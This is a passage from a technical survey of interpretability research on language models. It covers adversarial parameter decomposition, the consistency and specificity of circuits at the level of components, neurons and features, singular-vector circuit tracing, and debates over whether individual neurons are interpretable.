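They also decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play, and found 96 active subcomponents. One in the first MLP block was active only on "Woods". Suppressing its direction made "golf" much less likely and had little effect on the basketball sentence.

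### The 2026 method

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a whole language model with a method they call adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c U_c V_c^T + Δ

The remainder Δ contains whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the sum is always exact. Δ has a causal importance of 0 by definition, so the model should work without it.

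Every subcomponent now has a causal importance at each token position. An eight-layer transformer predicts all these values from the original model's activations, using later tokens as well as earlier ones. Judging by its dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the original model. This transformer determines which subcomponents count as needed, though it computes no part of the output.

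VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0.3, the mask can take any value from 0.3 to 1, and if g is 0, it can take any value from 0 to 1. The remainder gets a mask in the same way. Because the masks differ from one position to the next, the model in effect runs with different weights on each token.

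Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the model's predictions when r is random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the predictions when an optimiser chooses r to do the most damage |
| Importance minimality | High causal importance, as the sum of g^p |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important at many positions |
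| Remainder size | The mean squared entry of Δ |

The adversarial loss is the main change from the 2025 method. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random masks alone, an optimiser could easily break the resulting decompositions, making predictions worse than chance. Random sampling tests typical combinations of removals and can easily miss the harmful ones. VPD therefore searches for harmful values of r by gradient ascent throughout training.

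The exponent p in the importance loss falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At 0.4, a causal importance of 0.01 still adds 0.16 to the loss, compared with 1 for full importance, so the loss is close to a count of the subcomponents in use.

The frequency loss addresses a weakness of rank-one pieces. A single subcomponent can do two unrelated jobs, for example one when its input is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. If s is roughly the number of positions where a subcomponent is important, the loss for that subcomponent is proportional to

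s · log₂(1 + s)

The frequency loss is 4,484 for one subcomponent that is important at 500 positions, and 3,986 in total for two subcomponents that are important at 250 positions each. The importance loss would be the same in both cases, so splitting the two jobs lowers only the frequency loss.

### Why every combination must be removable

Suppose piece A adds 3 to a logit and piece B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all supposedly unneeded pieces at once could count both as unneeded. But removing A alone lowers the logit by 3, and removing B alone raises it by 3. VPD requires that removing any combination of unneeded pieces leave the output unchanged, so it must mark both as important.

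The stricter rule matters when researchers combine explanations of different prompts. Suppose a second prompt needs A but B has no effect there. If the explanation of the first prompt omits both pieces, a combined explanation contains A without B, and its logit on the first prompt is 3 too high. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of pieces needed on prompts x₁ and x₂. If every combination of unneeded pieces is removable, then

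f(x₁ with S₁) ≈ f(x₁ with S₁ and S₂ together)

and the same holds for x₂. Researchers could then build an account of the whole model from accounts of single prompts.

Without this rule, a decomposition could be a lookup table. It could have a separate piece for each training input that gives the right output on that input, plus one last piece that makes the sum equal the original weights. Keeping only each input's own piece would reproduce every output, but we would learn nothing from the pieces about how the network works. This decomposition fails once the masks leave some of the other pieces partly on.

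### A language model in 9,972 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, and left the embeddings whole. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1 percent, were causally important at any one position.

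The model's loss on new text depends on which subcomponents remain. The last column gives the share of the original training run it took to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Causal importance used as the mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
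| Causal importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents together reproduce the model almost exactly. Keeping only those that count as important at each position raises the loss by 0.23, to the level the model had reached after 12 percent of its training. The corresponding figure was 10 percent when a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD restricts all four layers at once, which is harder, but the percentages also depend on how long each model was trained.

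Many subcomponents have recognisable roles. For example, one value subcomponent responds to "and", "or" and "but", and a key subcomponent responds to "it". To test how coherent these roles are, the researchers had a language model pick out the one text that did not activate a given subcomponent. Once importance values below 0.1 were excluded, subcomponents did about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders.

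### Computations spread over several heads

The model stores the query matrices of a layer's six heads as one stacked matrix, and does the same for the keys, values and outputs. VPD decomposes the stacked matrices, so a subcomponent can belong to several heads at once. Splitting both the queries and the keys turns the attention score of one head into a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_c Σ_k (V_c · x_i)(U_c · U_k)(V_k · x_j)

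Here c indexes the query subcomponents, k indexes the key subcomponents, and each U is the part that belongs to this head. The current position is i and the attended position is j. The full formula also rotates the vectors according to the distance between i and j.

In the second layer, one query subcomponent is important at 96.7 percent of positions and one key subcomponent at 99.8 percent. In several heads, the two interact most strongly for nearby tokens. The usual test identifies one head in this layer as the clearest previous-token head. But removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, and no other query subcomponent in the layer had a comparable effect. Crediting this behaviour to a single head would leave out part of the mechanism.

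The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and common function words. That pair directs attention to syntactic boundaries at different distances in different heads.

A subcomponent can respond strongly and still be unimportant. One query subcomponent responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is". After "she", it still responds, but no matching key subcomponent does, so it hardly affects the attention pattern.

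These findings come from the layer whose decomposition looks least reliable. It has only 848 subcomponents in use, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in the other layers. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that something went wrong in decomposing this layer, partly because its MLP subcomponents interact unusually often. The ablation supports the role of the main query subcomponent but does not show that the layer's other subcomponents are the right ones.

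### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks with either VPD's important subcomponents or transcoders. VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active parts, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP block or active parameters. But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders usually learn to reproduce the activations at each layer.

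VPD's lead disappeared when the researchers also trained the transcoders on the final predictions. Some transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. These transcoders were trained on inputs from the original model, and the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on inputs with errors did badly on clean inputs, so they had evidently learned to compensate for each other's errors. VPD's increase in loss stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under both conditions and when the researchers replaced one block at a time.

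VPD also avoids feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one broad feature into many narrow ones. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available varied from half to four times the original, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

However, VPD finds rather different subcomponents each time it runs. The researchers matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart from a run with another random seed. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions, compared with 0.13 before training. Ordinary single-layer transcoders reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a particular subcomponent belongs to only one of many useful ways to divide the weights.

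### Six subcomponents or 150

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To trace this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues drew a graph whose nodes are subcomponents. The edge from a source s to a target t is

edge(s → t) = a_s · g_s · ∂a_t/∂a_s

where a is how strongly a subcomponent's read direction matches its input. The derivative covers only the direct effect, so it excludes routes through other subcomponents.

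Even a short prompt uses hundreds of subcomponents. To find those that matter for "her", the researchers relearned the causal importance values on this one prompt, rewarding a high probability for "her" and penalising importance. They did this once with all the unneeded subcomponents simply switched off, which left six. They did it again with random and adversarial masks, which left 150. They then tested both graphs in the same three ways:

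| Removal of the other subcomponents | Graph of 6 | Graph of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| By random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| By adversarially chosen amounts | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The smaller graph has two routes. In the first, two subcomponents in the first MLP block respond to "princess", and two in the last attention layer carry that information to "lost" and promote "her". Removing the last of these subcomponents from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". The second route runs from "lost" through two subcomponents in the third MLP block, which respond to verbs and promote a pronoun. The same six subcomponents also produce "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

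The adversarial test shows that the model would not reliably output "her" if only these six subcomponents were guaranteed to stay. They can produce the answer when everything else is off, but they can't suppress the routes to other words when some of those routes are on. The usual standard misses this problem and would rate the circuit as excellent, because it is tiny, makes sense, works on a related prompt, and gives the right answer a higher probability than the full model does. Random removal did not expose the problem either. Even for a 14-subcomponent graph found with random masks, the probability of the right answer fell below 0.0005 in the adversarial test.

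Most circuit searches similarly test a circuit with a fixed replacement for everything outside it. Passing this test shows that the circuit can produce the answer under those conditions, but not that the rest of the model was irrelevant in the normal run, where the answer had to compete with other possibilities. Bushnaq and colleagues expect this problem to affect a large part of the literature on circuits. It would help explain why small circuits can outperform the full model, as many on the *MIB* leaderboard do.

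The larger graph is not a complete account either. Its adversarial score is 0.443 and its score with the rest removed is 1.000, compared with 0.586 for the model. The second score is so high partly because the training objective rewards a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the model's probability. The number 150 also depends on the weight of the importance penalty and on the strength of the adversarial search, which took only four steps.

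For "The prince lost", the same procedure gave 160 subcomponents, of which 95 also appeared at the same positions in the princess graph. The small prince graph again had six subcomponents. Running the princess prompt with only those six made the model predict "his", which suggests that "his" is the default and that the princess route overrides it.

### Closing a bracket

The second case gives more direct evidence about the real computation than a failed adversarial test, in which an adversary chooses combinations of removals that no ordinary run of the model contains. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547, and adversarial pruning left a graph of 158 subcomponents.

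When the researchers removed the graph's second-layer attention output subcomponents at the "v" position from the full model, the probability of ">" fell to 0.015, which shows that the model needs them. When they removed the same subcomponents from the graph, the probability stayed near 1.000 in the usual test, which turns off everything outside the graph, but fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks. In this case, the adversarial test matched a simple ablation of the full model much better than the usual test did.

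The graph also shows two attention layers working in series. The second layer moves information about the open bracket to "v", which helps trigger a third-layer query for an opening delimiter. Removing the third layer's attention output subcomponents lowered the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still assigned probability to a closing bracket but no longer favored the kind that matched the open one.

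Whether two subcomponents seem to interact can depend on how the output is measured. Removing one of two MLP subcomponents that promote ">" lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The separate falls add up to 0.693, but the joint fall is only 0.501, so the two seem partly redundant. On the scale of log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the separate effects add up to 3.19 and the joint effect is 3.22. The apparent redundancy comes almost entirely from the fact that a probability can't fall below zero.

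### How much robustness is enough

VPD's decomposition also fails under a sufficiently strong adversary. The researchers measured the KL divergence between the original predictions and those under adversarial masks, giving the optimiser more and more steps to find them:

| Steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore makes the model much worse than a uniform guess.

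Complete robustness may be the wrong goal, however. Suppose that 100 idle subcomponents add noise to a logit, half of them adding 0.1 each and the other half −0.1. Their contributions sum to zero, and random masks typically shift the logit by only about 0.3, but an adversary that removes the negative half raises it by 5. This is the earlier case of 3 and −3 spread over many subcomponents, but here it seems wrong to say that the model is using all 100. A rule that demanded complete robustness would mark every one as important, and the explanation would no longer be short.

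The researchers' evaluation uses the same values of r for every text in a batch, which makes such noise harder to exploit because an adversary has to find flaws that affect many inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues have no settled standard for how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking whether a decomposition survives the removals that people would actually make when studying or editing a model. They also think a much more robust decomposition than theirs is possible.

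### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish their attribution graphs from computational graphs, which would specify how to calculate each node from the nodes before it. An attribution graph gives only the strength of each influence on one prompt. If an edge has a value of 2, we don't know how the target would change if the source doubled or another source disappeared. We also can't calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

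The missing part is mainly the nonlinear steps. Many subcomponents can affect the same neuron between the two matrices of an MLP block, and the neuron's response depends on their sum. A first, crude measure was how often two subcomponents drive the same neurons on the same tokens. Most pairs overlapped little, but a few subcomponents overlapped with almost all the others. The measure doesn't show whether these interactions affect the output.

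Even if the pieces are few and rank-one, the computation they perform may not be simple. Bushnaq and colleagues consider both properties stand-ins for a better measure of simplicity, which does not yet exist.

### Toward larger models

Decomposing a whole model still takes a lot of compute. As of July 2026, the four-layer model was still the largest language model anyone had decomposed in full. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the compute needed by decomposing only the mechanisms that handle a chosen set of texts.

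Their method trains on the chosen texts and on ordinary text at the same time. On the chosen texts, an adversary can remove the remainder Δ, so the subcomponents have to produce the right outputs without it. On ordinary text, Δ stays fully on and absorbs every mechanism that the chosen texts don't use. The ordinary text is essential because the activations on a few prompts cover only a few directions, which leaves the subcomponents' behavior in all other directions undetermined. Without ordinary text in training, the subcomponents still reproduced the right outputs on the chosen prompts, but removing any of them badly disrupted the model's outputs on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey see the same weakness in the earlier decomposition of GPT-2 small on two sentences.

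In one test, they decomposed the four-layer model using CSS code as the chosen text (CSS is a language for styling web pages). This took about 7 percent of the computation needed for the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested.

They then moved to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, about the size of GPT-2 small. For the two prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd", they found 248 subcomponents. Some mattered for only one of the prompts, so they could erase or swap the completions. This edit was more selective than an earlier one to the four-layer model's emoticons.

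In the four-layer model, these subcomponents appear to be more than an accident of training. When the researchers decomposed both prompts together, they got 77 subcomponents, 69 of which closely matched subcomponents they found by decomposing the prompts separately. Two runs with different random seeds also agreed more closely than full decompositions do.

Both the full and the targeted method can miss backup mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce an answer, a decomposition can mark one as important and the other as unneeded. Every permitted removal then leaves the answer intact, so even a perfect adversary would not detect the error. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that the targeted method may be more prone to this error, because the neglected mechanism can be absorbed into the remainder.

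## The same behaviours traced at several granularities

The results so far come from different models and tasks as well as different units, so comparing them does not show how the choice of unit affects what researchers find. To isolate that effect, they have to keep the model and task fixed and vary only the unit.

### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani built circuits of components and circuits of MLP neurons for the same six tasks in the same five models, which have 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Four tasks came from *MIB* (the indirect-object task, the questions about colours and the two levels of science questions), and the other two were two-digit addition and logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)". For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit with EAP-IG and kept the top 10 percent as that example's circuit. The task's circuit, S, contains the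 units that appear in at least half of these circuits.

A task's circuit is consistent if the same units recur from one example to the next. If C_i is the circuit of example i,

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

An example whose circuit has 20 components, 18 of them in S, has a reuse of 90 percent.

A circuit is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. Li and Subramani set the circuit's activations to zero, measured accuracy on 200 new examples, and computed

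specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

They also measured necessity, which is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of a random control, as a fraction of the original accuracy. The control has the same size as the circuit and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
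|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of components were consistent but not specific, and circuits of neurons were the reverse. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. The main exception was the indirect-object task, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

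In the two Gemma-2 models, the small number of MLP blocks explains much of the result for components. Each model has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. A circuit of the top 10 percent has 24 components, and under EAP-IG nearly all of them are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so these circuits would look consistent and overlap between tasks almost regardless of how the model works. But the gap was also close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models (between −0.6 and 2.7 points), whose circuits contain many more heads.

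The necessity scores for components are less reliable. For addition in Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. The control must come from outside the circuit, so it contains no MLP blocks and cannot match the circuit's mix of components. The specificity gap does not use this control.

The circuits being compared also differ in how much of the model they cover. In Gemma-2-2B, the average neuron circuit for a task contains 2,242 of 239,616 neurons, less than 1 percent, whereas removing a component circuit can take out most of the MLP blocks. Removing that much may ruin performance on every task, leaving no difference between tasks to detect. This would fit the result for the smallest component circuits, made from the top 1 percent of components, where the addition circuit was specific in most models.

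Many neurons can recur even when reuse is low, because the top 10 percent in Gemma-2-2B is about 24,000 neurons per example. But neurons recurred much less than components at every circuit size that Li and Subramani tried.

### Shared machinery, coarse units or noise

Li and Subramani consider several explanations for the overlap between component circuits. One is that every task needs the same general machinery. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attended mostly to the token that marks the beginning of the text, whatever the task. Another attended to the relevant parts of the prompt, such as digits in addition and names in the indirect-object task.

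On this view, tasks that share components do not necessarily share an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues found in 2024 that the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 Medium shared 78 percent of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as evidence of a common algorithm. But Li and Subramani found substantial overlap even between addition and science questions. Reusing components might also be a strength of the model, since general operations for finding and combining information would help it in new situations.

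Alternatively, components may be too coarse, because two tasks can use different neurons in the same MLP block. Neuron circuits barely overlap, which fits this explanation, but the tasks could still share neurons. A neuron that does the same general job on the original and contrasting prompts has the same activation on both, so EAP-IG would score it zero and leave it out of every task's circuit.

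Li and Subramani tested whether the components that belong to only one of two circuits are specific to that circuit's task. They used stricter circuits, made only of components that appeared in every example, and removed the shared and exclusive components separately. For most tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed the other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more. They suggest that these components are either noise from the attribution method or relevant parts that cannot support the task alone. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components eliminated 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks, so component circuits can sometimes isolate components specific to one task.

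### Two methods on one task

Switching the attribution method can change a circuit more than switching the task does. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 20 units each that share 10 have an index of 10/30, or 0.33.

At the component level, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 average between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Two circuits that each contained a random tenth of the model would overlap by about 0.05, so the methods agree more than they would by chance. But a difference between two published circuits may come from the methods rather than the tasks.

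Differences between the methods could explain this disagreement. RelP's scores leave out the effect of changing where a head attends. EAP-IG's scores include it, but Li and Subramani averaged the gradients over only five points. That was too few for components in the later comparison on the *MIB* tasks. The two methods also selected different mixtures of heads and MLP blocks.

The order reverses for neurons. The two methods' circuits overlapped by 0.16 on the same task, while the average overlap between different tasks was at most 0.12 in any model. Neuron circuits found by different methods therefore have mostly different members, but they still depend more on the task than on the method.

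### Features in place of neurons

Li and Subramani used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after each layer of Gemma-2-2B to test whether learned features combine the strengths of both units.

| Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
| Reuse | 91–100%, depending on the task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
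| Specificity gap (percent of original accuracy) | −0.2 | 29.7 | 28.3 |

Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Most of the improvement came from the addition task, where reuse rose from 4 to 41 percent. Larger autoencoders did not increase reuse on the three tasks tested.

The feature circuits were also about ten times smaller, with 226 units on average, but the cutoffs differed, so this does not establish that features are a more compact unit. Only 10,700 to 31,100 features per example received a score, and the researchers kept the top 10 percent of those. For neurons, they kept 10 percent of all neurons in the model.

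Results on the indirect-object task suggest why small units recur so little. When Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that recurred across examples, accuracy stayed at 100 percent. Removing the top 10 percent of features for each example instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. A fall of 12 nats divides a probability by about 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from one example to the next. If so, a circuit that includes only recurring units would leave out the part of the computation that determines the answer.

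### Measuring a neuron before the down-projection

An MLP block can look compact or diffuse depending on where researchers measure it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares the neurons' activations in Llama-3.1-8B with the block's output, which is produced when the block's second matrix, the down-projection, maps those activations back to the residual stream. Some earlier studies had used entries of the output as the "neurons" that they compared with learned features.

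The task was subject-verb agreement, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". For four kinds of sentences, the researchers scored units on 300 pairs and tested circuits of different sizes on 40 other pairs. Circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of output entries.

The likely reason is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the neurons' coordinates before applying it would change what the block computes, so training can favour distinct roles for individual neurons. No such function acts separately on the entries of the block's output. In GPT-2 small, each of the 768 output entries is a weighted sum of all 3,072 neurons' activations, so a single important neuron affects many entries.

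With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. RelP closed this gap, using one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Activations also had an advantage over outputs when the researchers scored units without contrasting prompts.

The study also reproduced the example of the capital of the state containing Dallas, using neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Small groups of neurons represented individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer. This shows that such steps can be found without a trained substitute, although the original attribution graph described a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

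A circuit of 200 neurons for verb agreement is consistent with the low reuse that Li and Subramani found. The 200 neurons were chosen by scores averaged over simple sentences with the same structure, and they need to restore a logit difference on average. Reuse is high only when the top-ranked neurons for each example are mostly the same across examples. Choosing between "is" and "are" also requires the same distinction every time, while the answer to an addition problem depends on the digits.

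### Singular vectors as units

An edge from one head to another's query shows that information passes between them, but not which part of the receiving head's weights reads it. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, add this information with singular vectors. The singular value decomposition writes a head's combined query-key matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

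W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_k^T

The attention score between the current position i and an earlier position j then becomes

score = Σ_k σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j)

apart from scaling and biases. Each piece is a channel that compares one direction u_k at the current position with one direction v_k at the attended position, and σ_k is its strength. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels. If σ_k is 4 and the two dot products are 1.5 and 2, that channel adds 12 to the score.

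The channels come from the weights alone, so they are the same for every prompt, but the prompt determines which of them carry a signal. An edge with a singular vector is more informative than an edge alone because it identifies both the sender and the direction through which the receiver's weights pick up the signal. The decomposition requires the u_k to be perpendicular to one another, as well as the v_k, and allows at most 64 channels, so one channel may mix several mechanisms. Franco and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that singular vectors often align with meaningful features.

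Their method, ACC++, works backward from the components that directly affect the answer:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions between which it attends strongly.
2. Split the residual stream at one of the positions into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output among the head's channels.
3. Use integrated gradients to rank these component-channel pairs by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax.
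4. Remove pairs from the top of the ranking until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed pairs become edges, and the search continues with the components that sent them.

The method takes one forward pass of the model and needs no contrasting prompt. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the average circuit had 85 nodes and 154 edges. The method does not trace what caused an MLP block to write its signal, and its threshold is a heuristic.

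Franco and colleagues traced 3,000 indirect-object prompts to see how the choice of unit affects a comparison of circuits. The prompts covered 15 wordings, each with the receiver's name either first ("Mary and John … John gave") or second ("John and Mary … John gave"). For each model, they grouped the prompts by how similar their circuits were, describing each circuit by its nodes, its edges, or its edges with singular vectors.

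The groups of circuits matched the prompt types better as the unit became finer. With singular vectors, GPT-2 small's circuits separated cleanly by the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's grouped mainly by wording. Gemma-2-2B showed neither pattern clearly. Noise alone should have made the groups harder to see, so the extra detail evidently reflects real differences in what the heads read.

Head 9.9, one of the name movers in GPT-2 small, appears in the circuits for both name orders, so it would count as a shared part in a list of heads. But the combined signals entering its query pointed in partly opposite directions for the two orders. When the receiver's name came second, four earlier heads marked it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the receiver's name came first, head 9.9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure. In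 other cases, different heads carried similar signals for the two orders.

These descriptions are suggestive. A language model checked them by judging whether each one fitted text that strongly activated its signal better than it fitted random text. By this test, 63 percent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2-2B.

Translating the task gave a similar result. The multilingual model mGPT used mostly the same components in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. When its circuits included singular vectors, they grouped first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixing most. The distance between circuits correlated with the genetic distance between the languages (0.88), but that figure is based on only six language pairs.

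Franco and colleagues also traced the Dallas prompt, in Gemma-2-2B. An MLP block supplies a signal that directs a head in layer 18 towards geographic associations. The head then attends from "is" to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. They describe no separate step for Texas. The model may not use one, or it may take that step inside an MLP block, which the method does not examine. The trace also accounts for where the heads attend, which attribution graphs take as given, but it could miss the intermediate fact that those graphs were designed to reveal.

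### The case for native neurons

Researchers moved from neurons to learned features partly because neurons had proved hard to interpret. As Cammarata recounts, Anthropic researchers in 2023 rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median score was 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

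In October 2026, Cammarata argued that better tools and modern architectures had changed the findings about neurons. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B looked at neuron poles. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron can do one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. He estimated that about 90 percent of poles had one main job, 7 percent had two related jobs, and researchers did not yet understand 2 to 4 percent.

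Cammarata attributes much of the remaining variety to gradual growth during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could mistake these for unrelated jobs. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

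Tigges and colleagues followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations to zero on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9 percent.

They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by how earlier neurons caused them and how later neurons used them. The method can therefore count apparently unrelated texts as one mode of operation if the neuron does the same job in them. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.

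AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used these to identify passages that activated a neuron. The judge was right 95 percent of the time, but the alternatives were random texts, which are easier to rule out than closely related ones. In a harder test, replacing a missing neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.

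*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

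In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different prompts, so this doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

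*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

However, interpretable neurons do not solve the consistency problem. If each neuron handles one combination of final digits, as the transcoder features for addition do, a person could understand every neuron in each circuit and still lack a short description of how the model adds.

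### Replies and criticism

The number of active neurons in the Qwen model is low partly because of how they are counted. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 percent. Counting the shared expert's neurons raises the figure to about 18 percent. A better rule, which ranks all these neurons together, needs 12 percent for the same loss.

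inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons in all four families of dense models (those without separate experts). In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number of neurons still rose because the models grew faster than the share fell.

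| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

286,000 neurons per token is far too many for a person to follow. But these neurons have to preserve nearly all of the model's predictive ability, and explaining one choice may need far fewer, like the 200 for verb agreement. The counts are therefore stronger evidence against whole models being sparse than against individual neurons being interpretable.

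The router may also make experts' neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This check has not been run on the Qwen model, whose router depends less on which token it receives.

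Some of the disagreement about superposition may be about where it occurs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not among the neurons. Superposition in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than the superposition saved. On this view, studying neurons directly makes sense even if the residual stream has superposition.

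Linsefors also cites the decomposition of the four-layer language model, which used fewer MLP subcomponents than the model has neurons. If the neurons implemented many more mechanisms than there are neurons, one might expect the decomposition to use more subcomponents than neurons. The count is limited evidence about how many mechanisms exist, because it comes from one small model and the training objective penalises using many subcomponents.

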